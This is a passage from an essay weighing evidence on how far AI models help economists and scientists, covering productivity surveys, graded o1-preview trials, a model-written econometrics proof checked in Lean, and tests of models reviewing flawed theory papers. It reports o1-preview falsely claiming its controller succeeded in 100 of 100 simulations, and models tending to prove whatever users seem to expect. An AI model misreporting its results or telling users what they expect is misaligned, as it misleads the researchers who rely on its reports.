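METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. These checks are suggestive, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and two inflated answers out of 349 can't establish an average bias.

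Survey answers can also move in the opposite direction from model capability. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the models did not get worse. The respondents may have been different people, or they may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI output.

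### Sixteen problems and a common form

Researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory were at a meeting at the University of Michigan when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Almost twenty researchers, mostly in mid-career, agreed to try the model on problems from their own fields. Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) collected the results less than a week later in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*.

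The 16 problems ranged from fusion experiments to the geometry of colour. For each, the researcher graded o1-preview from 1 to 5 on novelty, productivity, the quality of its solution, its strength as a colleague and the importance of having access to it. On the colleague scale, 5 meant a postdoc, 4 a PhD student, 3 a master's student, 2 an undergraduate and 1 high-school level or below. Most of the colleague grades were PhD student or master's student, a small minority were undergraduate, and one was postdoc. The researchers considered the solution acceptable or better in 80% of the projects, and strong or better in 40%.

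These grades are more informative than Cowen's praise for the same model that month. Everyone answered the same questions, including people whose problems o1-preview had failed to solve, so readers know how many attempts the successes came from. The scale also allowed a better model to score higher.

The form did not control for differences between graders. Each researcher picked the problem, decided how many hints to give and marked the result, knowing which model had produced it. They may also have had different standards for a PhD student in mind. One researcher described o1-preview as a mixture of postdoc-level memorised knowledge and "a confused undergraduate student". Averaging the grades for those two levels, 5 and 2, gives 3.5, between a master's student and a PhD student, which describes neither. People answering the question about access were told to include improvements they expected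 over the next few years, so a high grade may partly reflect hopes for future models.

Nearly all the participants said that o1-preview had made them significantly more productive, but nobody ran a comparison without it. The colour project took two days, and the researcher thought it would have taken two weeks without AI. METR's developers got this kind of estimate wrong. Another researcher reported a tenfold speed-up on some tedious algebra, including the time spent verifying the answer. Counting that time makes the estimate better, but the time without AI is still a guess.

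### Time saved and correctness

An expert needs different evidence to judge whether AI saved time than to judge whether its answer is right. An expert can check a proof from what is on the page, but estimating the time saved means comparing how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI.

The scientists caught errors by checking the work itself. In the colour project, o1-preview could not adapt its code for shortest paths between colours to a realistic colour space. After a long exchange with the model, the researcher followed the derivation by hand and found a sign error. The model fixed the code once the researcher pointed out the error.

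Another researcher asked o1-preview for a rule to stabilise a system whose controls keep reversing, like a car that sometimes goes right when you turn the wheel left. The researcher had solved this problem during a PhD. o1-preview reported that its solution had worked in 100 out of 100 simulations, but when the researcher ran the code, the system went out of control. Told about this, o1-preview attributed the failure to numerical errors and wrote a new version, which failed in the same way.

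In the fusion project, o1-preview claimed that an additive in the outer shell would reduce the early heating of the fuel by emitting more X-rays, but more X-rays would increase the heating. The researcher, who knew the field but was not an expert in it, noticed this mistake. However, the researcher was unsure about a claim GPT-4o had made, and warned that such errors are easy to miss when reading quickly. Pruet and colleagues could report only the errors that somebody caught, so their study can't show how many went unnoticed.

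Missed errors also distort estimates of time saved, because a user may count the work as finished before the errors are fixed. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated that AI-written code that had passed every human-written test would still take 26 minutes on average to make acceptable to the project, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the whole job. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

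METR's first trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is making them faster. It is weaker evidence that economists make the same mistake, or that developers still make it with current models. The closest parallel in economics is an economist revising estimation code they have maintained for years. An economist writing a first simulation in an unfamiliar language may well save as much time as they think. The AI Replication Games, in which teams reproduced published studies with and without AI, are closer to economists' work than METR's trial is.

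The trial gives no reason to distrust an economist who has checked a proof and says it is right. There is less evidence on correctness. The o1-preview exercise shows that a model can give confident wrong answers that look right to a non-specialist, and it suggests that experts sometimes miss these errors too. Economists may be more likely to miss them than the control researcher was, because a silent failure in estimation code produces a plausible coefficient rather than a system that visibly goes out of control. To find out how often economists miss such errors, someone would have to give them work with known mistakes and count the ones they find.

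## An unsolved econometrics problem given to GPT-6 Astra

Econometricians Andrews and Mikusheva (2026) report in *AI in Econometric Theory* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved a problem that had defeated them in work they began in 2019. The problem concerns two-stage least squares, a standard statistical method that economists use to separate cause from correlation. The paper includes the AI-written proof, which, unlike most research results, readers can check without relying on the people who reported it.

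### Two-stage least squares and weak instruments

A lottery for places on a training course is an *instrument*, something that changes who takes the course but affects wages in no other way. Suppose that winning raises the share of people who take the course by 60 percentage points rather than 100, because some winners drop out and some losers find a similar course elsewhere. If winning raises average wages by $600 a year, the course raises the wages of the people whose decision the lottery changed by an average of 600/0.6 = $1,000 a year. Economists call the effect of winning on taking the course the *first stage*, and its effect on wages the *reduced form*.

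Two-stage least squares combines several instruments. It uses them to predict who takes the course, then relates wages to the predictions. Suppose three cities hold similar lotteries, with first-stage estimates *π̂*₁, *π̂*₂ and *π̂*₃ and reduced-form estimates *ρ̂*₁, *ρ̂*₂ and *ρ̂*₃. The combined estimate is

(*π̂*₁*ρ̂*₁ + *π̂*₂*ρ̂*₂ + *π̂*₃*ρ̂*₃) / (*π̂*₁² + *π̂*₂² + *π̂*₃²).

With first stages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and wage effects of $600, $500 and $300, the result is 640/0.62, or about $1,032. The third city alone would give $3,000, but it gets little weight because its lottery hardly changed who took the course.

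The method becomes unreliable when the instruments are *weak*, meaning the whole first stage is small compared with sampling error. If winning barely affects who takes the course, the estimated first stage could easily be 0.001. A chance wage difference of $100 would then produce an estimated effect of $100,000. The usual confidence interval can also be misleading, as Lee and Porter explain in *Correct (and Incorrect) Inference with a Single Instrumental Variable* (2026). Many economists treat an instrument as safe if its *F* statistic, which measures how clearly the first stage stands out from noise, exceeds 10. Lee and Porter say this rule has no theoretical justification when there is only one instrument.

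### What it means to dominate

*Mean squared error* is the average of the squared distance between an estimate and the truth. An estimator that misses by $100 half the time and by $300 the other half has a mean squared error of (100² + 300²)/2 = 50,000. Because of the squaring, rare but enormous misses, which weak instruments produce, raise the mean squared error a lot.

One estimator *dominates* another if its mean squared error is never higher, whatever the true values are, and is lower for at least some of them. This standard is demanding. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always gives zero has no error when the course has no effect, so another estimator that does well only when the effect is large does not dominate it.

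The question is interesting only with three or more instruments. With one or two, two-stage least squares has an infinite mean squared error, so even an estimator that always returns zero dominates it. With *k* instruments, the chance that the first-stage estimates all fall within a small distance *r* of zero shrinks like *r*ᵏ, while the squared error grows like 1/*r*². Averaging the squared error therefore means integrating *r*ᵏ⁻³ near zero, and this integral is finite only if *k* is at least three.

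### What Andrews and Mikusheva could not prove

Two-stage least squares is a generalized method of moments (GMM) estimator. GMM estimates can jump when the data change only slightly, and Andrews and Mikusheva suspected that smoother estimators would do better. They proved a version of this in *GMM is Inadmissible Under Weak Identification* (2022). Any estimator that no other estimator dominates must be a limit of Bayesian estimators, which start from prior beliefs about the answer and update them. If there is a ceiling on how informative the data can be, these limits change smoothly with the data. GMM estimators don't, so some other estimator must dominate them.

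That argument has two gaps. It requires the ceiling and a bound on the quantity being estimated, and it shows that a better estimator exists without identifying it. Journals rejected the paper several times, partly for these reasons. Andrews and Mikusheva repeatedly tried and failed to close the gaps for two-stage least squares, both before and after the rejections.

GPT-6 Astra closed both. It proved, without assuming any bound on the strength of the first stage or the size of the effect, that other estimators dominate two-stage least squares when there are three or more instruments, and it gave formulas for several of them. The proof also covers cases in which the course helps some people more than others. The earlier theorem is still broader in that it applies to the whole GMM family and to many ways of penalising errors besides squaring them.

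### How the proof works

The proof begins by splitting the estimate in two. The errors in the first-stage and reduced-form estimates are correlated because both come from the same people. Subtracting the part of *ρ̂* that moves with the first-stage error leaves *â* = *ρ̂* − *Γπ̂*, where the matrix *Γ* describes the correlation, and *â* is independent of *π̂*. Substituting this into the formula, with the matrix *W* standing for the weights on the instruments, gives

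estimate = *b*(*π̂*) + (*π̂*′*Wâ*) / (*π̂*′*Wπ̂*), where *b*(*π̂*) = (*π̂*′*WΓπ̂*) / (*π̂*′*Wπ̂*).

The part labelled *b* cannot grow without limit. If every first-stage estimate becomes ten times smaller, the numerator and denominator both become a hundred times smaller, so *b* stays the same. In the textbook case where the errors are equally variable for everyone, *b* is a constant equal to the value that an ordinary regression of wages on course attendance approaches in large samples with weak instruments.

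The remaining term is noisy. Halving the estimated first stage, *π̂*, halves the term's numerator but quarters its denominator, so the term doubles and its variance quadruples. As *π̂* approaches zero, this variance grows without limit.

The central lemma shows that dropping the noisy part lowers the mean squared error, provided the estimated first stage is close enough to zero, even though *b* can be far from the truth. Suppose there is one instrument and both estimates have a standard error of 1 with independent errors, so that *b* is zero. The true first stage is 0.1 and the true effect is 10, which makes the true reduced form 1. If the first-stage estimate is 0.1 away from zero, it is almost as likely to be −0.1 as +0.1 (49.5% against 50.5%). The estimated effect centres on the true value of 10 if the first-stage estimate is +0.1, but on −10 if it is −0.1. The wrong sign contributes 0.495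 × 20² = 198 to the mean squared error, and noise in the reduced form adds another 100, for a total of 298. Dropping the noisy part leaves an estimate of zero, which always misses by 10 and so has a mean squared error of 100.

The estimate can be far off even when the true first stage is strong. If the true first stage were 3 but an unlucky sample produced 0.1, the estimated effect would centre on 300 or −300 when the true effect is 10.

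The last step is to shrink the estimate towards *b* only in these bad samples. Let *Q* be the Wald statistic, which equals the number of instruments times *F* and is near zero when the estimated first stage is. In the textbook case, one of the better estimators is

*b* + min(1, *Q*/0.5) × (two-stage least squares − *b*).

If two-stage least squares gives 40, *b* is 5 and *Q* is 0.1, the new estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 12. When *Q* is above 0.5, the estimate stays the same. Because squared error is convex, moving a fraction of the way towards *b* gives at least that fraction of the gain from moving all the way. Estimates from samples with a small *Q* therefore improve on average, and the rest don't change. Since samples with a small *Q* are always possible, the mean squared error falls for every true value, as dominance requires.

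GPT-6 Astra also found an estimator that multiplies the noisy part by 1 − e^(−*τQ*), where *τ* is a constant. It adjusts every sample slightly, so it needs a separate proof. Neither estimator dominates the other.

### A small gain in practice

The note tests the new estimators in simulations based on 70 published regressions that have at least three instruments and come from only two papers. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error for the exponential estimator with its most carefully tuned *τ*.

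| True values assumed in the simulation | Average reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First stage and reduced form both zero | 31% | 86% |
| The published estimates | 0.08% | 3.7% |
| A range of plausible values around the estimates | 0.46% | 22% |

The first row assumes that the instruments do nothing, so the effect is undefined and the figures in that row are for variance. At the published estimates, all four estimators tested improve on two-stage least squares by less than 0.1% on average and by at most 3.7%. Two of the 70 regressions account for nearly all of the gain.

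Weak instruments are common in economics. Of 121 published regressions that Andrews and Mikusheva examined in 2022, 56 had an expected *F* below 10. But the new estimators need *Q* to be small, which is a much stricter condition than a low expected *F*. Forty of the 70 regressions have 21 or more instruments. With 21 instruments, sampling noise alone makes *Q* about 21 on average, so even a useless first stage will almost never produce a *Q* small enough for the correction to matter.

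The theorem also assumes that the estimates are exactly normal and that the size and correlation of their errors are known. Economists have to estimate that size and correlation, and the note does not prove that dominance still holds when they do. The model answered a question that specialists cared about, but the answer gives applied economists little reason to change their methods.

### Checking the proof in Lean

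Andrews and Mikusheva's report is stronger than most because the problem was fixed before GPT-6 Astra existed. They wrote in their 2022 paper that the proof "does not deliver a dominating estimator," so they could not have shaped the question to suit the model. Gans's time-travel conjecture, by contrast, came up during the conversation in which o1-pro proved it. Andrews and Mikusheva had also tried to solve their problem themselves. Their attempt shows that it was hard for two leading specialists, though it isn't a formal human baseline because nobody recorded their hours.

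Both economists then reviewed the proofs carefully, used AI to check them and released a computer-checkable version in Lean. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. *Smart Scaffolding* (Aldighieri, 2026), a set of slides for a reading group on AI and economic theory, illustrates this strictness with the statement 0 + *n* = *n*. The definition of addition gives *n* + 0 = *n*, but the reverse order needs a proof by induction. The statement holds for 0, and if it holds for *n*, then 0 + (*n* + 1) = (0 + *n*) + 1 = *n* + 1, so it also holds for the next number.

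A Lean proof changes what readers have to take on trust. When Cowen and Sumner disagreed about o1's essay, readers had to decide whose judgement to believe, whereas anyone can run a Lean file. Lean also protects against a problem Gans noticed, that models try to prove whatever the user seems to expect. Andrews and Mikusheva expected two-stage least squares to be dominated, and a model might have given them a plausible argument for this even if it were false. Lean would reject such an argument.

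Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in English. For example, Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, assigns the value zero to an ordinary integral that doesn't converge. Under a careless definition of mean squared error, two-stage least squares with one instrument would therefore have an error of zero instead of infinity. Checking the definitions takes much less work than checking every line of the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject. Lean also cannot check whether the 70 simulated regressions are representative, or whether the theorem matters.

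### When the tidiest proof is the least checked

According to *Theorist Toolbox*, published in June 2026, economists do not yet routinely formalise objects such as equilibria and incentive constraints in proof assistants such as Lean. To find out what could take Lean's place, its author, Moran Koren of Ben-Gurion University, gave three arrangements of AI models the open problem of how to design incentives that discourage students from choosing easy courses and instructors from inflating grades.

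In the simplest arrangement, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof in one pass, with instructions to leave no gaps and to flag anything it had not proved. In another, Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to refute them. Koren judged the objections himself, because some were false alarms, and he also ran simulations. In the most elaborate arrangement, several agents shared the work and had to mark every unproved step, and a reviewer could reject results.

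The single pass produced the most polished of the three documents but the least verified, with no numerical check. Its proof that no student would lose by taking part works if the aim is to measure how hard courses are, but can fail if the aim is to measure students' ability, which is what most readers would want. The document acknowledged this limit, but such disclosures can't cover problems the model hasn't detected.

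Codex caught three false claims that Koren had initially believed. One was that the payments to instructors could balance, so that the scheme needed no outside money. Codex showed that no smooth payment rule could do this and keep the incentives intact. Another was that a grading adjustment removed a bad incentive in every sample, when it did so only on average. In the third arrangement, the reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading, because instructors could score better by reporting the same number every time.

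One person ran this test on one problem, and the three arrangements produced different incentive designs, so it can't show how often a second model catches errors. It does show that a finished appearance is poor evidence of correctness, which also applies to Andrews and Mikusheva's note. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the note's whole technical part, with some revisions at the authors' request, and it reads like a competent journal article, but a false version could have read just as well.

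### Attempts, hints and expertise

Lean can establish that the theorem is true, but not how reliably GPT-6 Astra proves theorems of this kind. Andrews and Mikusheva do not report how many times they ran the model, so the proof could have come from a single attempt or been the one success in fifty. They also do not report how long the model worked or what their prompts contained.

Running time also matters, because two reports of a model solving a problem are hard to compare if one run took ten minutes and the other took a day. In a comparison published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the economist Pietro Ortoleva found that a weaker model working for a long time often gets further than a smarter one working briefly. He narrowly preferred GPT-5.6 to Anthropic's Fable for economic theory because GPT-5.6 could work for longer, even though Fable might be more intelligent.

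*TheoPhysEval*, the physics test that Tabarrok drew attention to, reports how often models succeed without human hints. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, but a typical problem on the test would take a world expert about a day or less, so the score doesn't measure how often the model can solve econometrics problems that experts have failed to solve over several years.

The note does disclose that the models failed to find a formula Andrews and Mikusheva had asked for, for an estimator that dominates two-stage least squares and that no other estimator dominates. The note proves that such an estimator exists but doesn't give its formula, which is the same kind of gap that the 2022 paper had. Disclosing the failure makes the note more informative than a report of success alone, but selective reporting is still a problem, since two economists whose model had failed completely might never have written a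 note.

It is also unclear how a less expert user would have done. Andrews and Mikusheva knew which version of the question was worth asking. Someone who asked whether any estimator dominates two-stage least squares with one instrument could have received a correct proof that always answering zero does, and mistaken it for a discovery. Andrews was also an experienced user of AI. A month earlier, in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had released a system for reworking published studies. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (Andrews 2026), notes for PhD students dated April 2026, Andrews warned that models' output can be wrong "in ways that require expertise to detect".

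### From checking proofs to writing them

From 2025, Andrews and Mikusheva found models helpful for checking proofs, but despite sustained experimentation, they did not find them particularly helpful for writing their own proofs before early 2026. Andrews's notes from April support that date, and he wrote them six months before the new result, so hindsight can't have shaped them. At that point he rated models as only "OK" at proofs in general, but found GPT 5.4 Pro substantially better than himself at proofs in convex analysis, a branch of mathematics used in optimisation.

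This is better evidence about model generations than a series of enthusiastic reviews, because the same two people judged the models on the same kind of work over more than a year, by whether the models helped them. They presumably also got better at using the models, and the surrounding software improved, so some of the change may not come from the models. The order in which the abilities appeared is also informative, but a model can be useful for checking without catching every error. Toda's tests, which use four published theory papers with known errors, more directly address whether models catch errors.

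The timeline can't show how much better GPT-6 Astra is than the previous generation. Andrews and Mikusheva do not report giving the two-stage least squares problem to an earlier model, so GPT 5.4 Pro might have solved it too. Giving that model the problem without web access, and with the same prompt, software and time limit, would help settle this.

The failed follow-up question offers a cleaner comparison, because Andrews and Mikusheva have recorded that the current generation could not answer it and plan to try again with later models. But those models may have an advantage over GPT-6 Astra if they trained on the note, which contains the proof that the estimator exists and a condition that its formula must satisfy.

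## Four published theory papers with known errors

Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, tested models' proof checking more systematically than Andrews and Mikusheva, who judged it from their own experience. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) reports giving AI models four published theory papers, each with a flaw he had helped find or correct. He asked about the key result and, if the model missed the flaw, asked more pointed questions.

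Toda gave all four papers to each of Gemini, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. He also gave one to Refine, an AI reviewing tool that several of the top five economics journals are trying out, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026).

### Tirole's missing case

In 1985 Jean Tirole studied *bubbles*, in which an asset's price exceeds the present value of its dividends. People in his model work when young and save for old age, either in productive capital or in the asset. Proposition 1(c) covers economies in which dividends grow at a rate below population growth but above the interest rate that would prevail without the asset. Suppose that interest rate is 1% and dividends grow by 2%. Each dividend then has a higher present value than the one before, so their total present value is infinite, which no price can match. Tirole concluded that such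 an economy must have a bubble.

The argument works only if the interest rate settles at 1%. Tirole reasoned that without a bubble the asset's value per person shrinks to zero, so the interest rate approaches what it would be without the asset. He overlooked the possibility that capital shrinks to zero too. Scarce capital earns a very high return, so the interest rate can rise without limit. The dividends then have a finite present value, and a bubble isn't necessary.

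Pham and Toda (2025), in *Rational Bubbles on Dividend-Paying Assets*, constructed an economy in which this happens. They chose a path along which capital runs down to zero and worked backwards to the dividends that would produce it. In their numerical example the population is constant, dividends shrink by about 1% a period, and the interest rate without the asset would be about −9%, so Tirole's conditions hold. But capital starts at 1% of its normal level, and savings that could have rebuilt it go into the asset. Pham and Toda compare this to the silver that Spain took from the Americas, which paid for imports while Spanish manufacturing declined. They also proved that the proposition holds if the economy starts with enough capital and dividends are small enough.

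Toda asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, the free version built into Chrome, whether the proof of Proposition 1(c) was logically correct. Gemini replied that it was "logically sound". Toda quoted the doubtful passage, objected that Gemini was drawing a global conclusion from a local condition, explained why dividends complicate the dynamics, and finally described the case in which capital goes to zero. Gemini defended the proof each time. Its last defense was that capital can't run out because the return on capital becomes infinite as capital gets scarce. In Pham and Toda's counterexample, the return also becomes infinite, but capital still runs out. Gemini accepted the error only after Toda uploaded the correction.

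Claude also called the proposition correct at first, then admitted the gap after a few challenges. It failed to construct a counterexample. When Toda supplied the production function from his own counterexample, Claude solved the model numerically and claimed success, but its example violated one of the proposition's assumptions. Refine's report listed several issues that Toda considered nitpicking. In the subsequent chat, Refine conceded after several exchanges that the proof was incomplete. It then needed few hints to produce a counterexample, though it left out some details.

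ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did best. Asked to check the proof, it replied that the result and the core logic were correct but that the printed proof was not fully rigorous, because it did not justify a step about the existence of an equilibrium. Toda had a different flaw in mind, though this criticism may have been fair. An earlier working paper, Pham and Toda's *Asset Prices with Overlapping Generations and Capital Accumulation* (2025), also calls Tirole's existence proof problematic. Toda then quoted the passage and said he didn't understand why the interest rate had to settle. With that hint, ChatGPT Pro found the missing case, and after several more prompts it gave a counterexample with a complete proof.

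### Holdings that never settle

In *Bubbles and constraints on debt accumulation*, Narayana Kocherlakota (1992) models people who live forever and trade a single asset, with limits on short selling. Under Proposition 4, if an equilibrium has a bubble and a person's holdings of the asset never converge, then the present value of that person's endowment (their income from outside the asset) is infinite. The proposition is true, but the original proof wrongly assumed that holdings that never converge must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size *b*. Kocherlakota and Toda (2023) corrected the proof.

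That assumption is false. Suppose an investor holds 2 + sin(log(*t* + 1)) shares in period *t*. The sine moves between −1 and 1, so the investor's holdings move between 1 and 3. They never settle, because the logarithm grows without limit and keeps carrying the sine through new cycles. But the logarithm grows more and more slowly, and the sine of a number never changes by more than the number does. The investor's trade between periods *t* and *t* + 1 is therefore at most

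log(*t* + 2) − log(*t* + 1) = log(1 + 1/(*t* + 1)) < 1/(*t* + 1).

The investor has almost 3 shares in period 4, almost 1 in period 110, almost 3 again in period 2,575 and almost 1 around period 59,600. Every trade from period 99 on is smaller than a hundredth of a share, and every trade from period 9,999 on is smaller than a ten-thousandth. Whatever *b* is, jumps as large as *b* eventually stop.

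The jumps would help prove that the endowment is infinite. A bubble grows at the rate of interest, so its present value per share never falls. If that value is $10, buying *b* shares costs at least $10 × *b* in today's money, and doing so infinitely often costs an infinite amount. The investor can't save the proceeds of earlier sales, because there is no other asset to keep them in, and the dividends have a finite present value. The money must therefore come from the endowment, so the endowment must be infinite. This argument fails if the purchases keep shrinking, because infinitely many costs can then have a finite sum.

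One repair is to add up the purchases over each upswing from 1 share to 3. Each upswing requires buying at least 2 shares, which costs at least $20 in today's money however small the individual trades are. There are infinitely many upswings, so the total cost is infinite and the proposition still holds.

Toda asked each model to check the proof of Proposition 4. Gemini called it sound and then insisted that the jumps follow from the failure to converge. Once Toda told it that the steps might shrink to zero, it gave a correct counterexample, sin(√*t*). Claude judged the proof "essentially correct in its logic" but noticed that one step lacked full justification. When challenged, it gave two counterexamples, one of them very similar to Kocherlakota and Toda's. ChatGPT Pro found the error from the opening prompt alone. It gave the counterexample sin(log(*t* + 1)) and a corrected proof, which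 Toda considers more elegant than the one he had published.

### A disputed bubble and a gap in Toda's own proof

Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang's 2018 paper, which presents a theory of rational stock price bubbles, does not fit neatly into a list of errors. A rational bubble normally means that a price exceeds the present value of dividends even though everyone is rational. Hirano and Toda (2025), in *Toward Bubble Clarity*, proved that the price always equals the present value of dividends in Miao and Wang's model. Miao and Wang (2025), in *Responses to "Toward Bubble Clarity"*, replied that the complaint was mostly semantic, that their model goes beyond the traditional definition, and that Hirano and Toda had found no error. According to Hirano and Toda's *Cry Wine and Sell Vinegar* (2025), Miao and Wang accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The remaining dispute is over whether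 the paper should have used the word "bubble".

In his opening prompt, Toda quoted the paper's claim, said that the earlier studies it cites all use the standard definition of a bubble, and asked whether the paper's model generates bubbles under that definition. This prompt came close to stating the objection. Claude and ChatGPT Pro both answered no, and Claude added that reasonable people in the field disagree about the broader use of the word "bubble". Gemini answered yes because it accepted that the term Miao and Wang call a bubble is one. After Toda pointed out a contradiction, Gemini found his website and his published comment.

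Toda co-wrote the last paper, *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2018), which showed that standard models of saving can't explain why wealth is more concentrated at the top than income. The argument uses Proposition 5, which says that people always spend at least a fixed fraction of their wealth. This limits how large a fortune they can build through saving alone. The proof had a gap concerning continuity, the property that a small change in one quantity produces only a small change in another. Their *Corrigendum* (2020) fixed the gap with stronger assumptions, which Toda describes as economically harmless. Economists still rely on the corrected result, for example in *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026).

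Toda was disappointed with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so he broke his own rules and used Gemini 3.1 Pro for this paper. Gemini and Claude both called the proof of Proposition 5 correct when asked to check it, and both acknowledged the gap when Toda raised continuity. ChatGPT Pro found gaps in response to the first prompt but still rated the proposition very likely true.

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
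|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole | Accepted the flaw after reading the correction | Admitted it after a few challenges | Found it after one question about the passage |
| Kocherlakota | Accepted it after Toda described it | Found it when challenged | Found it from the opening prompt |
| Miao and Wang | Found Toda's criticism online after he pointed out a contradiction | Agreed with Toda from the opening prompt | Agreed with Toda from the opening prompt |
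| Stachurski and Toda | Admitted it when Toda raised continuity | Admitted it when Toda raised continuity | Found it from the opening prompt |

### Checking a result and knowing which one to check

Toda writes in the abstract that no model found a true error "without substantial human guidance". Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) reprinted only the abstract, so its readers would not have learned that ChatGPT Pro needed no follow-up questions on three of the four papers. Given that result, Toda's claim is true only if the opening prompts count as substantial guidance.

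Every opening prompt gave some guidance by naming the proposition or definition in dispute, which a referee with a new manuscript doesn't get. Refine's initial report on Tirole was the only run in which nobody named a result, and it missed the flaw.

Toda concludes that AI makes it easier to check an argument once somebody suspects a flaw, but can't yet reliably find the flaw itself. His evidence for the first claim is good. The second rests mainly on Tirole's paper, where ChatGPT Pro missed the error even with the proposition named, and would presumably have missed it with less help. For Kocherlakota's paper and Toda's own, we don't know whether ChatGPT Pro would have found the error if Toda had only asked whether anything in the paper was wrong.

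Models had a good record in 2026 of finding counterexamples when people told them which conjectures to try to disprove. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) collects more than 15 counterexamples that GPT Pro helped to find over 12 months in combinatorics, number theory and other fields. But everybody knows that a conjecture might be false. Readers, whether people or models, have little reason to look for a counterexample to a published proposition, because it comes with a proof.

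Counting prompts is a poor way to record steering. ChatGPT Pro needed only one follow-up question on Tirole, but that question quoted the passage and identified the inference that fails. Five rounds of "are you sure?" would have disclosed less. A more informative record is what the user had disclosed when the model first stated the flaw: only the paper, the result to check, the passage, the nature of the flaw, or the correction itself. On that scale, ChatGPT Pro needed the passage for Tirole and only the result for Kocherlakota, while Gemini needed the correction for Tirole. Toda links to his transcripts, so readers can classify the hints themselves, which few expert reports allow.

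A model's admission of error is weak evidence if it comes after repeated challenges. Gemini told Toda that his scepticism was "completely justified" but kept defending the proof. Gans found that models try to prove whatever the user seems to expect, and such a model might also admit to gaps in a valid proof. A counterexample is better evidence because someone can check it. *Theorist Toolbox* uses a similar rule to sort a second model's objections. An objection is real if it comes with a counterexample or identifies a particular step that does not follow, and a false alarm if it reflects a difference in conventions or a demand for conditions that are already standard. By that rule, Toda's complaint about Miao and Wang is close to a difference in conventions.

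### What ChatGPT could have read

A model can also appear to find an error by reproducing a correction from its training data. The corrections to Kocherlakota and to Stachurski and Toda had been public for years, as had the criticism of Miao and Wang, which Toda (2024) explained on his website in *Nonexistence of Rational Bubbles in Miao and Wang (2018)*.

Toda considers the Tirole test the cleanest because *Econometrica* published the correction only in May 2026. He ran ChatGPT Pro on 29 May with web search off so that it could not look up the correction. He also switched off memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. This was sensible because he had already discussed the proposition with the free version.

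Neither switch removes what a model learned in training, and the correction was online long before *Econometrica* printed it. *Bubble Economics* (2023), a review article that Toda co-wrote, already described Proposition 1(c) as only "an important conjecture". In January 2025 Pham and Toda posted the working paper on Tirole's model, with an example in which the proposition fails. Toda recounts in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (2026) that *Econometrica* rejected that paper but invited a shorter comment on the proposition. A version of the comment went online in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025, so all three texts could have been in the model's training data.

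Toda mentions the July version in a footnote, but he is "reasonably confident" that ChatGPT Pro constructed its counterexample, partly because it differs from his own. The counterexample does assume different preferences, but Toda was also struck by its production function, which in the simplest case behaves near zero exactly like his own *k* log(1 + 1/*k*). Both 2025 working papers contain that expression. ChatGPT Pro may have learned it from them, or anyone who works on the problem may arrive at something similar.

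If ChatGPT Pro saw the correction in training, that could explain its counterexample but not why it first called the proposition correct. The Tirole test is therefore stronger evidence that the model missed the error than that it came up with the counterexample itself.

### No sound papers to compare

Toda gave the models only papers that he considered flawed, so a program that answered "this proof has a gap" for every paper would have scored perfectly.

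Suppose a paper has 20 results, one of which is wrong, and two models each catch wrong results 70% of the time. A model that raises false alarms on 2% of sound results will average 0.4 false alarms on this paper. One that raises them on 40% will average almost eight, and the economist will have to check them all to find the one real error. Toda's tests can't distinguish these two models. By naming the flawed proposition, he also removed the opportunity for false alarms on the paper's other results.

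His paper does contain two hints about how models assess correct work. When *Econometrica* conditionally accepted Pham and Toda's comment, the editor ran it through Refine, which produced a sophisticated report that included some incorrect statements. ChatGPT Pro confirmed the corrected proof of Proposition 5, although the document it was given was identified as a correction.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how to measure false alarms. Human experts reviewed 316 issues that an AI checker had raised in 60 published papers on artificial intelligence and confirmed 263 as genuine mistakes, so about one in six was a false alarm. That rate may not apply to economic theory, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, but Toda's tests provide no comparable figure.

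The corrections would make good controls. A tester could give one copy of a model Kocherlakota's original proof and another copy the repaired one, with the same opening prompt and the same challenges. If the model concedes a gap in both proofs, the concession is little evidence that it found the original error.

The sample is also very small. Given only the opening prompt, ChatGPT Pro found the flaw in two of the three papers with mathematical errors, apparently in one conversation per paper. Even if the three were a random draw from all flawed papers, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. But Toda chose them because he knew the errors well. He also wrote the prompts, decided when to push the model harder and judged the answers. For the last three papers, he did at least decide in advance which papers, models and type of opening prompt to use, and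 he disclosed where he departed from that plan.

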